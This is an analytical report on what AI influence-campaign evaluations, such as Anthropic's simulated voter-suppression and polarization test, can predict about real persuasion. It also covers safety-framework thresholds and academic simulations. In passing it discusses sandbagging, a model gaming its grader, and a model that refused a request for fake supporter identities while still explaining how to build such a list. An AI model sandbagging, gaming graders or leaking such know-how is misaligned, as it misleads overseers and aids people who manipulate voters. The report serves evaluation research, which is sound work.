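# Completing Influence Campaign Tasks and Changing Public Opinion: What AI Evaluations Can and Cannot Predict

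## What a test of an AI-run influence campaign is meant to show

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that a version of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model had scored near the maximum on a test in which a model runs a covert social media campaign in a simulation. The company would not conclude from this that the model could influence real people.

An influence operation, or influence campaign, is a coordinated and usually deceptive effort to change what a public believes or does. Much of the work is clerical. Operators invent personas, which are fictitious people presented through one or more online accounts, and write what they say. The aim is often astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look like the spontaneous view of ordinary people. Language models can now do much of this work, so developers test how much a given model can do alone. They run the tests in a sandbox,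 a closed environment where the model's actions don't affect any real platform or person.

Running such a test in a sandbox makes it safe, but it also removes the audience that the campaign is meant to influence. Anyone who uses a sandbox score to make a claim about real voters or readers therefore has to infer how those people would respond.

### From finished tasks to changed opinions

A typical campaign involves six kinds of work:

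1. Planning: settling on a goal, an audience and a message.
2. Acquiring the accounts through which the personas will speak.
3. Writing posts and replies that fit each persona.
4. Posting them.
5. Adapting when a platform removes accounts or when the audience shows no interest.
6. Measuring the response and feeding the results back into the plan.

The simulated environment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model tools for creating and acquiring accounts, posting, and tracking metrics. It also imposes bans and rate limits that the model has to get around. The task score is the number of rubric points the model earns for carrying out the steps of the campaign.

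All six are things an operator does, and a campaign can complete every one of them without a single reader changing their mind. Whether anyone does depends on four further quantities:

average opinion change ≈ reach × share who pay attention × persuasive effect × persistence

Reach is the share of the target public that sees the campaign's content on a screen at least once. Attention is the share of those people who take the content in rather than scrolling past. Persuasive effect is the average change in attitude among people who receive a message, compared with a control group that does not. Persistence is the share of that effect remaining at a later measurement, for instance on polling day.

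Reach, attention and persistence are normally fractions between zero and one. Persuasive effect is measured in units such as points on an attitude scale, and the final result is in the same units. The average change across a whole public will therefore usually be smaller, often much smaller, than the change among the people who received the message. Even a very persuasive message barely moves the average if almost nobody sees it, or if everybody sees it but forgets it within days. An analyst who overestimates reach tenfold also overestimates the final result tenfold, however carefully someone measured the persuasive effect.

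The formula uses "≈" instead of "=" because, in practice, its factors come from different sources. The product would equal the average change if researchers could follow one group of people through the whole sequence, recording who saw the content, who took it in, how far those particular people moved and how much of the movement lasted. But an estimate of reach may come from platform data, and an estimate of persuasive effect from an experiment on volunteers. The people a real campaign reaches may differ from those volunteers. For example, if they follow partisan accounts because they already agree with them, their opinions have less room to shift, and the experimental figure will be too high for them.

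All four factors depend on the model completing its tasks. It has to publish a post before anyone can see it, and the account has to stay active long enough for the platform to show the post to people. But a model can finish every task and still reach almost no one, because people may not look at what it publishes.

The product also omits several factors. Opponents run counter-campaigns, and journalists and fact-checkers reply, so people who receive the message may soon hear the other side, which lowers the true effect relative to the product. Persuaded readers may also repeat the claim to friends who never saw the original post, which raises it. Backlash can reverse the effect. When the public learns that a foreign government or a hired firm was behind a "grassroots" movement, some people may turn against the side it was supposed to help. Finally, the product estimates only a change in opinion,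 so predicting whether a campaign will keep voters at home also requires an estimate of how that change affects what people do.

### Three terms for the gap between a score and an outcome

Specialists in testing have a vocabulary for this problem, developed largely for exams and psychological questionnaires.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A mathematics exam full of long, convoluted sentences partly measures reading, so a child who can do the sums may still fail it. Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score predicts the real outcome of interest. A driving test has criterion validity if people who do well on it go on to have fewer crashes. A surrogate measure is an easily measured quantity that stands in for an outcome that is hard to measure. A parent who can't judge piano playing might track a child's progress by counting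 hours of practice. Hours and skill usually rise together, but a child who learns that only the hours count may put in the time without improving.

The construct validity of a campaign task score depends on what the score is claimed to measure. There is a reasonable case that it measures the ability to carry out a campaign's operations, since the tasks resemble that work. The score is a surrogate for influence, and its criterion validity for that purpose stays unknown until somebody compares scores with changes in a real audience. Anthropic makes a similar distinction, judging that the model "demonstrates operational capability in running influence campaigns" but that its effectiveness against real humans remains unproven.

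The score is still useful. A model that cannot keep its accounts running will not run a successful campaign unaided, so a low score is fairly good evidence against that particular danger. A high score is weaker evidence that the danger exists. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, makes the same point more generally, stating that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous level of capability, but that passing them does not establish that a model has reached it.

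Even a low score is limited evidence that a model could do little for an influence campaign. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may later draw out more. A team that manages its own accounts and uses a model only to write persuasive posts also does not need the model to be good at account management, so a low campaign score would be a poor measure of how much the model helps that team.

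### The thresholds that rest on the inference

AI developers attach consequences to tests of this kind. Anthropic does so through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets the legal rules for advanced models in California and the European Union. The framework has two tiers for harmful manipulation.

A model has Tier 1 capability if it can automate more than 50% of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run deceptive influence operations from end to end, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. For Tier 2, it must also show interpersonal capabilities, such as building relationships autonomously and exploiting trust, and be able to manipulate a target's beliefs over the long term without the target's awareness.

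These definitions cover the four-factor chain unevenly. Tier 1 concerns only completed tasks. Tier 2 also starts with tasks but adds conditions about persuasive effect (trust) and persistence (long-term belief). As worded in the system card, neither tier mentions how many people a campaign must reach or how far their opinions must move. The 10% figure also has no stated unit. It might refer to working hours, to decisions or to actions that a person approves, and the choice could determine whether a model meets the threshold.

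Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2 on the company's test, but Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" for two reasons. First, the test appeared saturated, meaning that top scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. Second, part of the Tier 2 definition concerns things only human participants can experience, such as coming to trust the model, and Claude simulated the test's targets. Anthropic said it would continue to strengthen its safeguards while building a more realistic evaluation.

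Google DeepMind set a different threshold in September 2025, when it introduced a "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). The term refers to a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes countermeasures. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), in its April 17, 2026 version, sets two conditions for reaching this level. The model must be able, through its exchanges with people, to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in settings the company has identified as high-stakes, and the result must be additional expected harm at a severe scale, relative to a world without generative AI.

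This threshold concerns effects on people who are talking to the model. Being able to open accounts and manage personas is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to cross it. The company's testing fits this definition. Google DeepMind (2026) described a study that records participants' attitudes, randomly assigns them to a non-AI baseline or one of two AI conditions, and then measures their attitudes and behaviour. This design estimates persuasive effect directly but does not measure reach.

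Google DeepMind's rules treat a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels as an acceptable risk for deployment. A model that reaches the manipulation level needs a safety case, a documented argument that its safeguards are adequate, before external release. A test that wrongly places a model below that level would therefore allow its release without that scrutiny. The company calls the manipulation level exploratory and says the research behind it is at an early stage. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of such a model because it expects the harm to unfold relatively slowly and believes society has workable defences against large-scale misuse.

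In the European Union, developers can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that the nonprofit evaluator METR based mainly on the Code, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that a developer always has to assess, along with cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In its August 2025 wording, METR attributed the choice of these four to their potential for cascading effects, their asymmetric impact or the difficulty of containing them.

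The template defines harmful manipulation as deliberately distorting what people believe or do, with "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" as possible targets. Averaging results across the public makes sense for a campaign aimed at millions of voters, but very little sense for an attempt to deceive one minister, where reach means getting through to a single person. The template also requires model evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results carry over to conditions outside the test. A developer who offers a sandbox score as evidence of influence will have trouble meeting that standard without a human comparison.

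In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy and weapons threats. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion in April 2025. Under the new criteria, a risk became a tracked category only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Severe harm meant thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of its challenges called for systemic or societal solutions. The company said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the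 removal.

OpenAI did not say which of the criteria persuasion failed. The definition of severe harm is an obvious candidate, because a shift in opinion produces no casualty count. Persuasion would also have had trouble meeting the "measurable" criterion, which OpenAI explained as the ability to build evaluations of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". This amounts to requiring criterion validity, which campaign task scores do not yet have.

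Thirteen months later, the category returned in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which exists to meet legal requirements, including the EU Code. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, with influence operations and election interference among the examples, but sets no capability tiers for it. OpenAI (2026) calls its approach exploratory and argues that measures such as monitoring after release may address these risks better than evaluating models before release. It adds that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

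Anthropic's documents show a similar division. When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework in December 2025, it did not name harmful manipulation among the risks covered. It now does so on its voluntary commitments page. The thresholds listed on that page for its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Both companies therefore include manipulation in the document they wrote for regulators but not among the thresholds they chose for themselves. They probably include it more because of legal duty than because of how they rank the dangers.

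OpenAI's preference for monitoring has some merit, because real operators reveal things about real campaigns that no sandbox contains. But a model developer mostly sees what an operator asks for and what the model writes in reply. Most of the evidence about whether readers saw the posts, believed them or remembered them is on platforms run by other companies.

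## Anthropic's simulated campaign test and what its score counts

Anthropic introduced its campaign test in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In July it rebuilt the test with stronger simulated defences, explaining that platforms' defences and operators' methods had both grown more sophisticated. Less than six weeks after the new version appeared, Mythos 5.1 scored close to the maximum.

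### One run of the test

In each run, the model gets a goal and a set of simulated social media platforms, and it has to carry out a campaign lasting several simulated weeks. It works through a harness, software that connects a language model to tools. The model issues a command, such as publishing a post, and the harness executes it and returns the result. The model then issues its next command based on that result.

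Anthropic uses two scenarios. In the voter suppression scenario, the model runs an astroturfing campaign to lower turnout and enthusiasm for one candidate. In the domestic polarization scenario, it uses emotionally charged messages to inflame divisions between demographic groups.

The bans and rate limits in the simulation test whether the model can keep a campaign running after a setback. Anthropic made the work harder in the July version, which is described in the system card for Claude Opus 5. The model now has to obtain a phone number and an email address before it can open an account, and it can read replies to its own posts. In some runs the operator also changes the campaign's objective halfway through, so a model that sticks to its first plan will be working towards the wrong goal.

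A grader scores each run out of 32 points using a rubric, a list of what to look for. Anthropic calls the result a "campaign execution score". The system cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do not list the rubric's items or their weights.

Anthropic runs the test on a "helpful-only" model, a version that has had less training to refuse harmful requests. The versions it releases refuse both scenarios, so testing them would show almost nothing about what the underlying model can do. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview results, reports that in April the fully trained model refused from the start and completed close to 0% of the tasks.

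### The April and July versions

The April version had 70 success criteria for each scenario, and the score was the average share that a model met. The same summary gives these figures for the helpful-only models:

| Model | Criteria met, voter suppression | Criteria met, domestic polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |

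Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was more capable than earlier models but still needed substantial human direction for most operational steps. It could not manage personas and networks effectively by itself, coordinate the delivery of content, or carry out social engineering (tricking people by winning their trust) at scale. External evaluators reached a similar conclusion.

Mythos Preview therefore met almost 60% of the criteria in one scenario while needing a person's direction for most of the steps. The share of criteria met is not the share of the work that a model can take over. This matters for reading the later scores, because Anthropic defines its tiers by how much of the work a model automates and how much human oversight remains. Mythos 5.1 earned 29.5 of 32 points, or 92%. Those points grade how well the model did on its own, not how much help it would have needed to do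 the job properly, so the score doesn't mean that a human would have to supply the other 8% of the work.

In July Anthropic changed the scale of the test as well as the simulation. Earlier versions varied the difficulty by adjusting platform friction. The new version has three difficulty tiers that differ in the number of personas, the set of platforms and the length of the campaign. Anthropic also raised the number of runs from three to eight for each scenario at each tier, which makes 48 runs per model. The published scores use only the 16 runs at the highest tier.

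The score for each scenario is the median of its eight runs, the midpoint between the fourth and fifth highest scores. If every run earns a whole number of points, a median of 29.5 means that four runs scored at least 30 and four scored 29 or less. Using the median limits the effect of one disastrous run on the result, but it also makes it impossible to tell how often such runs happen.

Anthropic scored three existing models on the new version alongside Opus 5, and added Mythos 5.1 in September:

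| Model (helpful-only) | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Domestic polarization (out of 32) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 | 20.25 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 | 22.5 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 | 23.75 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 | 24.75 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 | 29.0 |

Comparing these numbers with the April percentages would not show a reliable trend, because the simulation, the rubric, the difficulty tiers and the type of average all changed.

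In the April version, all three models scored 8 to 21 percentage points lower on polarization than on voter suppression. In the July version, three of the four models scored higher on polarization, even though Anthropic had kept both scenarios the same. The July models were newer, which may explain some of the reversal, but the new rubric and obstacles probably explain more. The gap between a model's two scores is therefore poor evidence about whether polarizing a country is easier than keeping voters at home.

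Small differences between models deserve similar caution. Mythos 5 scored three points higher than Opus 4.8 on voter suppression and half a point lower on polarization. Anthropic gives margins of error for several other tests in the same system cards but none for this one, so readers can't tell how much the medians would change if it repeated the test. Mythos 5.1's 5.5-point lead over the next-best model on voter suppression is less likely to be due to chance.

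On September 22, three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 results, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5.5 was more capable than Opus 5 on the test and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Because the test is saturated, the slight difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 is weak evidence of which would run the better campaign.

### Where the Tier 2 range begins

In July Anthropic judged that Opus 5 "remained well below" the capability needed to run an autonomous operation. In September it placed Mythos 5.1 within the range it associates with Tier 2. The two models' polarization scores differ by only 2.5 points.

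Neither system card gives the score at which the Tier 2 range begins. The published scores narrow it down a little, if "well below" means that Opus 5 fell outside the range. If a model has to reach the same minimum in both scenarios, that minimum lies between 23.5, Opus 5's weaker score, and 28.5, Mythos 5.1's weaker score. If Anthropic uses the average of the two scenarios, the minimum lies between 24.75 and 29.0. If reaching it in one scenario is enough, it lies between 26.0 and 29.5. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a model scoring 27 in both scenarios would count as Tier 2.

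Anthropic's verbal descriptions make the scale harder to interpret. It described Opus 5 as "slightly ahead" of Sonnet 5, with leads of 5 and 4 points in the two scenarios, or 9 in total. Mythos 5.1 led Opus 5 by 6 and 2.5 points, or 8.5 in total, yet Anthropic described Opus 5 as "well below" an autonomous operation and placed Mythos 5.1 in the Tier 2 range.

These descriptions could all be right. Points near the top of a rubric may be much harder to earn than points in the middle, and Anthropic may have relied on what its staff saw in the runs as well as on the totals. When it wrote that Opus 5 would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign, it called this an assessment and did not derive it from the score. But if the conclusion depends on staff judgment, the score is only one input among several, and outsiders can check little if Anthropic publishes the score without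 its reasoning.

Anthropic's biology tests have the same problem. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2, which again has a section on malicious influence campaigns. Mowshowitz wrote of the card's biology results that "we need clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold." He agreed with Anthropic's decision in that case but doubted that its method would catch a dangerous jump in capability in advance. The same request applies to the campaign test. Its scale has only 32 points, and Anthropic could publish a cut-off in one sentence.

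### Why a score in the Tier 2 range was inconclusive

Anthropic gave saturation as one reason for withholding a Tier 2 verdict. The scores rose by 5.5 and 5.0 points from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is now 2.5 and 3.5 points below the maximum, so the test could not record another improvement of the same size.

Saturation alone is an odd reason to doubt that a model has passed a threshold. A student who gets nearly full marks in a hard exam has passed it, even if the examiner can't tell how much more the student knows. Saturation matters here only if the simulated campaign is easier than a real Tier 2 operation, so that a model could get nearly full marks and still fall short of the threshold. Anthropic appears to believe this, since it wrote that the test no longer clearly separates levels of capability near the threshold. In that case, the range it associated with Tier 2 was too generous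 from the start.

The stronger reason is that the test has no human targets. This was already true in July, before Mythos 5.1 was tested. Even a perfect score of 32 in every run would not have proven the parts of Tier 2 about trust and long-term belief.

For Tier 2, then, the test can only rule a model out or be inconclusive. Medical screening tests often work this way, and they are useful when a positive result leads to a more accurate test. Until Anthropic finishes its more realistic evaluation, a model that is as strong as Mythos 5.1 or far more dangerous should get the same "inconclusive" result.

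### How the score can overstate influence

A rubric adds up points, but the steps of a real campaign depend on one another. For example, a hypothetical 32-point rubric could give four points for each of eight parts of the work, one of which is keeping accounts active. A campaign that did the other seven perfectly but lost every account before anyone saw its posts would have no effect on public opinion, yet it would earn 28 points, half a point less than Mythos 5.1 earned on polarization.

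Anthropic's actual rubric may guard against this, for example by giving more weight to the steps that everything else depends on. But the total alone can't show whether the points a model missed were minor or would have made the campaign fail. That would be the most useful thing to know about Mythos 5.1, which missed about three points in each scenario.

The difficulty tiers may also reward the wrong thing. The highest tier requires the largest operation, which tests organisation, but it isn't obvious that larger operations have more influence. A larger network gives a platform's investigators more to find, and one account that a community already trusts might influence it more than a hundred that it ignores. A model could therefore become much better at managing large numbers of personas without becoming any better at changing minds.

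Better-written posts face a similar limit. Renée DiResta, a researcher who studies online manipulation, writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains an open question whether they influence public opinion. A campaign test can register an increase in quantity, and perhaps in quality, but neither increase would answer that question.

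### How the score can understate the danger

In the test, the model has to do everything itself, but real operators don't. Besides managing accounts, a team with money can buy advertising or pay people with large followings to repeat its message. Experienced staff can choose when to run a campaign and drop a slogan when they notice it backfiring.

Human help is most useful when a model's weaknesses are concentrated in a few places, so the same score could describe a valuable assistant or a mediocre one. Sonnet 5 missed 13.5 points in the voter suppression scenario. If it lost most of them through poor account management, a team that handled the accounts itself might get nearly everything it wanted from the model. If the losses were spread across planning, writing and adaptation, the team would have far more to fix.

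The published score may also understate what Opus 5 can do, because it covers only the highest difficulty tier. Anthropic doesn't publish the scores for smaller operations, which are presumably higher. Opus 5 may be far from able to run a large campaign across many platforms but quite able to run a small one aimed at a single town.

Operators misuse released models without waiting for one that can do the whole job. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence operations. The people behind these cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, concerning illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), involved the Fable or Mythos models. The influence operations that Anthropic caught therefore did not use the class of model that now has the highest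 score on its test, partly because access to Mythos is restricted.

Anthropic says that the test assesses whether a model "could meaningfully uplift a malicious actor". Uplift is the improvement in a person's or group's results from using an AI model, so measuring it requires comparing their results with and without the model. In the test, the model works alone. Anthropic reports no score for a human team attempting the same campaign, with or without Claude, so it is unclear whether 29.5 points is better or worse than a competent hired team would get.

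The score probably overstates a model's ability to shift public opinion unaided, because it measures only how well the model executes the campaign, and the audience is simulated. It probably understates how much a model adds to a capable team, especially for the models in the middle of the table. No single correction to the score would fix both errors.

### Graders and evaluation awareness

In July Anthropic revised the rubrics to make grading "more objective, consistent, and grounded in real world tradecraft". It doesn't say in either system card whether people or models award the points. A model quite likely does the grading, since Anthropic uses Claude to grade its test of political even-handedness and a campaign lasting several weeks produces a lot of material to read.

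Taking the median of eight runs removes much of the effect of random grading errors, but not of a consistent bias, which would affect all eight. A grader might give too much credit for fluent writing, or accept a confident plan as proof that the model carried it out. If Claude does the grading, models from one family play the operator, the audience and the judge, and a weakness they share could go unnoticed in all three roles. Two points of undeserved credit would hardly change anyone's view of Sonnet 5, but they could easily decide whether a model near the Tier 2 boundary falls inside it.

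The usual check is to have human specialists grade a sample of the same runs and report how often they agree with the model. Anthropic reports no such comparison in its accounts of the campaign test.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could distort the score in either direction. The score would be too low if the model deliberately held back, which researchers call sandbagging. It would be too high if the model produced what a grader would score highly instead of a good campaign. The model might also carry on as usual, or try harder because it believed that no real voter would be deceived, and neither would undermine a test of raw ability.

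Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says that evaluation awareness may be more widespread than the company believes, and lists this as a limitation of its case on misaligned models. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, but that use was mostly everyday work, not a simulated election campaign. In its account of the campaign test, Anthropic doesn't mention how often the model remarked that the platforms were fake.

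### Refusal by the released models

The fully trained versions of all these models refused to take part in either scenario, which is reassuring about how Claude responds when someone openly asks it to suppress votes. The refusals don't lower the capability score, because they come from additional training that leaves the underlying ability in place. Someone who stole the model and trained the refusals away would have something close to the helpful-only version.

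The scenarios are also unusually easy to refuse, because the model is told the purpose of the assignment at the outset. A real operator can ask for one innocent-looking piece at a time. Anthropic's separate tests on election integrity give some idea of how much this matters. Without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of single harmful requests. In longer conversations, where a simulated user gradually pushed for more, it responded appropriately 90% of the time (with a margin of error of 5 points). In one conversation, a user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model declined each time, but in declining it described how someone could put such a list together.

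Refusal and ability can also change independently. On the campaign test, the helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 was slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. The trained version of Opus 5.5 handled extended conversations about influence operations worse than Opus 5 had. An operator who relied on getting past refusals might therefore have found Opus 5.5 both easier to misuse and more capable than Opus 5. Anthropic's released models refuse the test outright, yet the influence operations in its misuse report all involved released Claude models.

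## Simulated platforms and simulated audiences

Anthropic's campaign test scores only the operator. Several university groups have built simulations that also score the audience, and some of them report how far a campaign moved opinion or how many votes it shifted. These figures can change a great deal depending on how the designers decide a simulated person reacts to a post, whether they write a rule or pick a language model to generate the reaction.

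### How a post becomes a change of opinion

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) publish the whole sequence for their simulator in *IO Factory*. The simulated platform has ordinary users, called civilians, and operator accounts that run the campaign on private instructions from an automated manager.

The platform's rules determine who can see a new post. A civilian may come across it because they follow the account, or through search or trending topics, and the simulator records the encounter as an exposure. A language model acting as a judge then rates the post: whether it bears on the opinion under study, which side it takes, how persuasive it is, and how confident the judge is in that reading. A formula turns the ratings into a movement on a scale from 0 to 10:

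change in opinion = persuasiveness × trust in the source × reader's update weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × judge's confidence

The judge supplies the persuasiveness, direction and confidence. The other terms come from the civilian or the simulator's settings. For example, the repetition weight shrinks each time the same civilian sees the same post, down to a fixed minimum.

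Finally, the researchers run the same population without the operators or the manager and subtract any change in opinion that occurs there. They need this baseline because simulated opinions drift on their own as civilians read one another's posts.

Each step contains assumptions about people. Under the formula as written, a post either moves a reader towards the view it argues for or leaves their opinion unchanged. A clumsy post can push a reader the other way only if trust in its source can fall below zero. The reader's current opinion affects the result only in that nobody can move past the ends of the scale.

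Using a language model to judge the outcome is another weak point of these simulations. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) used two language models to label the final stances of simulated people in an exploratory experiment on misinformation. The two models gave the same label only 43.6% of the time, and their labels differed on the direction of the treatments' effects.

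The formula a simulation uses for repeated exposure can double a campaign's measured effect, as an invented example shows. A campaign wants a town of 1,000 simulated voters to support a new bridge toll. Its post reaches 500 of them three times each, and the first reading raises their support by 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. If each repeat has a quarter of the force of the first reading, each voter reached moves by 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.3 points, and the average effect across the town is 0.15 points. If repeats keep their full force, each voter reached moves by 0.6 points, and the average effect is 0.30 points. The post, platform and voters are the same in both cases, and subtracting a baseline in which nobody moves does not change either result.

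Both rules are defensible, since people tire of a slogan but a familiar claim can also come to seem truer. In IO Factory, how strongly repeated messages count and the update rate are both settings. Because the formula multiplies its terms, doubling the update rate should roughly double every reported effect, as long as few civilians reach the end of the scale.

Zhu and Chang (2026) found something similar in a simulation of hotel bookings. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, they tested two marketplace rules meant to protect buyers, and the rules appeared to increase the combined gains of buyers and sellers. But the agents under the rules also received a different format for offers and a different procedure for choosing among them. When agents with and without the rules had the same format and procedure, the benefit fell by 92% with the smallest model, from 87.4 units to 7.2, and became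 a loss with the middle-sized model.

Researchers can avoid writing an update rule by asking a language model what the simulated person now believes. Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) did this in *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*. They gave the model a simulated person's profile and the posts that person had read so far, then asked it five questions about the campaign's claim, once before the campaign and four times during it. This method still relies on assumptions about how people respond, but they are inside the model, so researchers can't change one at a time to see its effect, as they could with the terms of a written rule.

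### Opinions, hashtags and votes in four simulations

Two other studies measured behaviour more than belief. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, by Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues at the University of Southern California (2025), examines how AI operators coordinate. *On Capturing the Narrative*, by Vassar, Masood and Pearce (2026), describes a contest at the University of New South Wales in which student teams built bots to influence a fictional election.

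| Study | The simulated public | The campaign | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olejnik and colleagues | 10,000 civilians whose opinions a formula updates | 1,000 operator accounts | Opinion on a 0–10 scale |
| Buitrago López and colleagues | A network of 1,000 accounts, with a language model answering belief questions for them | 4% to 45% of accounts | Reach and belief change |
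| Orlando and colleagues | 40 agents played by one language model, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users | 10 operator agents | Hashtag use, re-shares and comments |
| Vassar and colleagues | 4,000 citizens run by language models | 108 student teams with up to 41 accounts each | Opinions, engagement and votes |

Olejnik and colleagues ran two campaigns 13 times each, each time with a matching baseline run without operators. One campaign tried to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and raised them by 0.130 and 0.132 points relative to the baseline. The other tried to lower trust in public institutions, which fell by 0.336 points more than in the baseline. The two increases are each about 1.3% of the scale, and the decrease is about 3.4%. The campaigns controlled one account in eleven and had some recorded interaction with about half of the civilians.

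Much of the gap between the two campaigns comes from how often the formula changed a civilian's score at all. In the first campaign, 29% of exposures changed a score on eating insects and 34% changed one on Russia. In the second, 90% of exposures changed a score. The judge may have found many ordinary political posts relevant to public institutions but very few relevant to insects. So the larger effect might mean that trust in institutions is easier to damage, or only that the judge counted more posts as relevant.

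All three effects were statistically significant, but the test treats each pair of simulation runs as one observation. It therefore shows that rerunning the simulator would very probably produce similar results, but not whether people would respond that way. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. They also ran a simulation with 100,000 civilians, but only to show that the software could handle that many.

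The Murcia study separates reach from belief change more clearly. Buitrago López and colleagues compared three tactics, with five runs at each level of attacker presence:

- **Introducing a new narrative.** This reached more than 80% of ordinary accounts only when the campaign controlled 30% of the network. Beliefs moved mainly at high levels of control.
- **Amplifying a narrative that was already popular.** Reach was typically above 80% even with few attackers, but the tactic added little to a rise in agreement that was happening anyway.
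- **Replying to a popular narrative with a competing one.** With 4% of the accounts, the campaign reached more than 90% of its audience in four of five runs. Agreement with the original narrative fell, although it rose in the baseline.

Agreement rose while the amplification campaign was running, so without a baseline the campaign would have looked like a success.

The ranking of the three tactics is less certain than it looks because each was tested on a different topic. The new narrative was about immigration, the amplified one was about relations between China, Europe and the United States, and the replies were about the war in Ukraine. The simulated people may have been easier to persuade about Ukraine. Reaching them was also easier than reaching people on a real platform, since the simulation had no moderation and no recommendation algorithm.

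The study's main belief score also has a technical problem. It compares a person's five answers before and after the campaign using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The researchers first normalise each set of answers. If they do this by scaling the five numbers to add up to one, as the measure normally requires, a person whose agreement doubled on every question would show no change. The study's plots of average belief are therefore a better guide to its results than the divergence score.

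Orlando and colleagues told ten operator agents to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag among 40 ordinary agents, half of whom were sympathetic to the campaign. They did not measure opinion. They tested three arrangements, with three runs of each. In the first, the operators knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they held regular strategy sessions as well.

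The operators coordinated almost fully once they knew who their teammates were. When they knew only their goal, 82% of their re-shares went to one another's posts. This rose to 96% when they knew their teammates, and was 94% when they also held strategy sessions. Ordinary agents re-shared each operator post an average of 0.75 times when the operators knew only their goal, 1.02 times when they knew their teammates, and 1.19 times when they also held sessions. The number of comments hardly changed, and the operators' audience became no more diverse.

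More than 80% of sympathetic agents had used the hashtag by the time they had seen ten operator posts containing it. Orlando and colleagues note that using the hashtag need not mean endorsing the campaign; people also use hashtags to argue with them or mock them. The study is good evidence that model-run accounts can coordinate without a human directing each step. It is weaker evidence about reach, because 50 agents can all encounter one another quickly. Ballon reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that the team later found consistent results with 500 agents, but gives no figures for that version.

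The New South Wales contest was the only one of the four to end in an election. Over four weeks, the teams' bots published 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of everything on the platform. Each simulated citizen had a 40-part profile, including age, job and political leaning. After each interaction, a partly random function determined whether the citizen's opinions changed.

Victor, the left-leaning candidate, won narrowly. When the organisers reran the simulation without the bots, his opponent Marina won with a swing of 1.78%, according to *Capturing the narrative* (Open Forum, 2026), a reprint of the organisers' own article. *Inside the cyber competition that trains students to detect* (Mackey-Laws, 2025), the university's report on the contest, said this margin could be decisive in the real world.

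Among 4,000 voters, 1.78% is about 71 votes. The organisers describe one election with bots and one without, and two elections without bots would also have differed somewhat by chance. If every vote were a coin toss, two elections this size would differ by at least 1.78 points about one time in nine. Most of the citizens presumably had firmer preferences than that, which would make such a gap rarer, but they also influenced one another, which would make it more common. A few repeat runs would show how much of the swing was due to chance.

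The teams were also split roughly equally between the two candidates, so the swing is the net result of two opposing campaigns and a poor guide to what either could have achieved unopposed.

The contest's scoring had flaws that matter for any test with a leaderboard. When a citizen changed their mind, every team whose posts the citizen had read since the last update got credit, including teams whose posts had made no difference. Another part of the score rewarded likes and re-shares. Vassar and colleagues concluded that this favoured volume over nuance, and seven students said they had abandoned plans for subtle influence and turned to spam. According to Mackey-Laws, one team's 40 bots could push a post to the top of the trending page by liking it together, without having to persuade any citizens.

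### One source or four

Coordinated accounts may persuade people because several people seem to agree, or simply because their audience sees more posts. Most simulations can't separate these explanations, because adding accounts also increases exposure.

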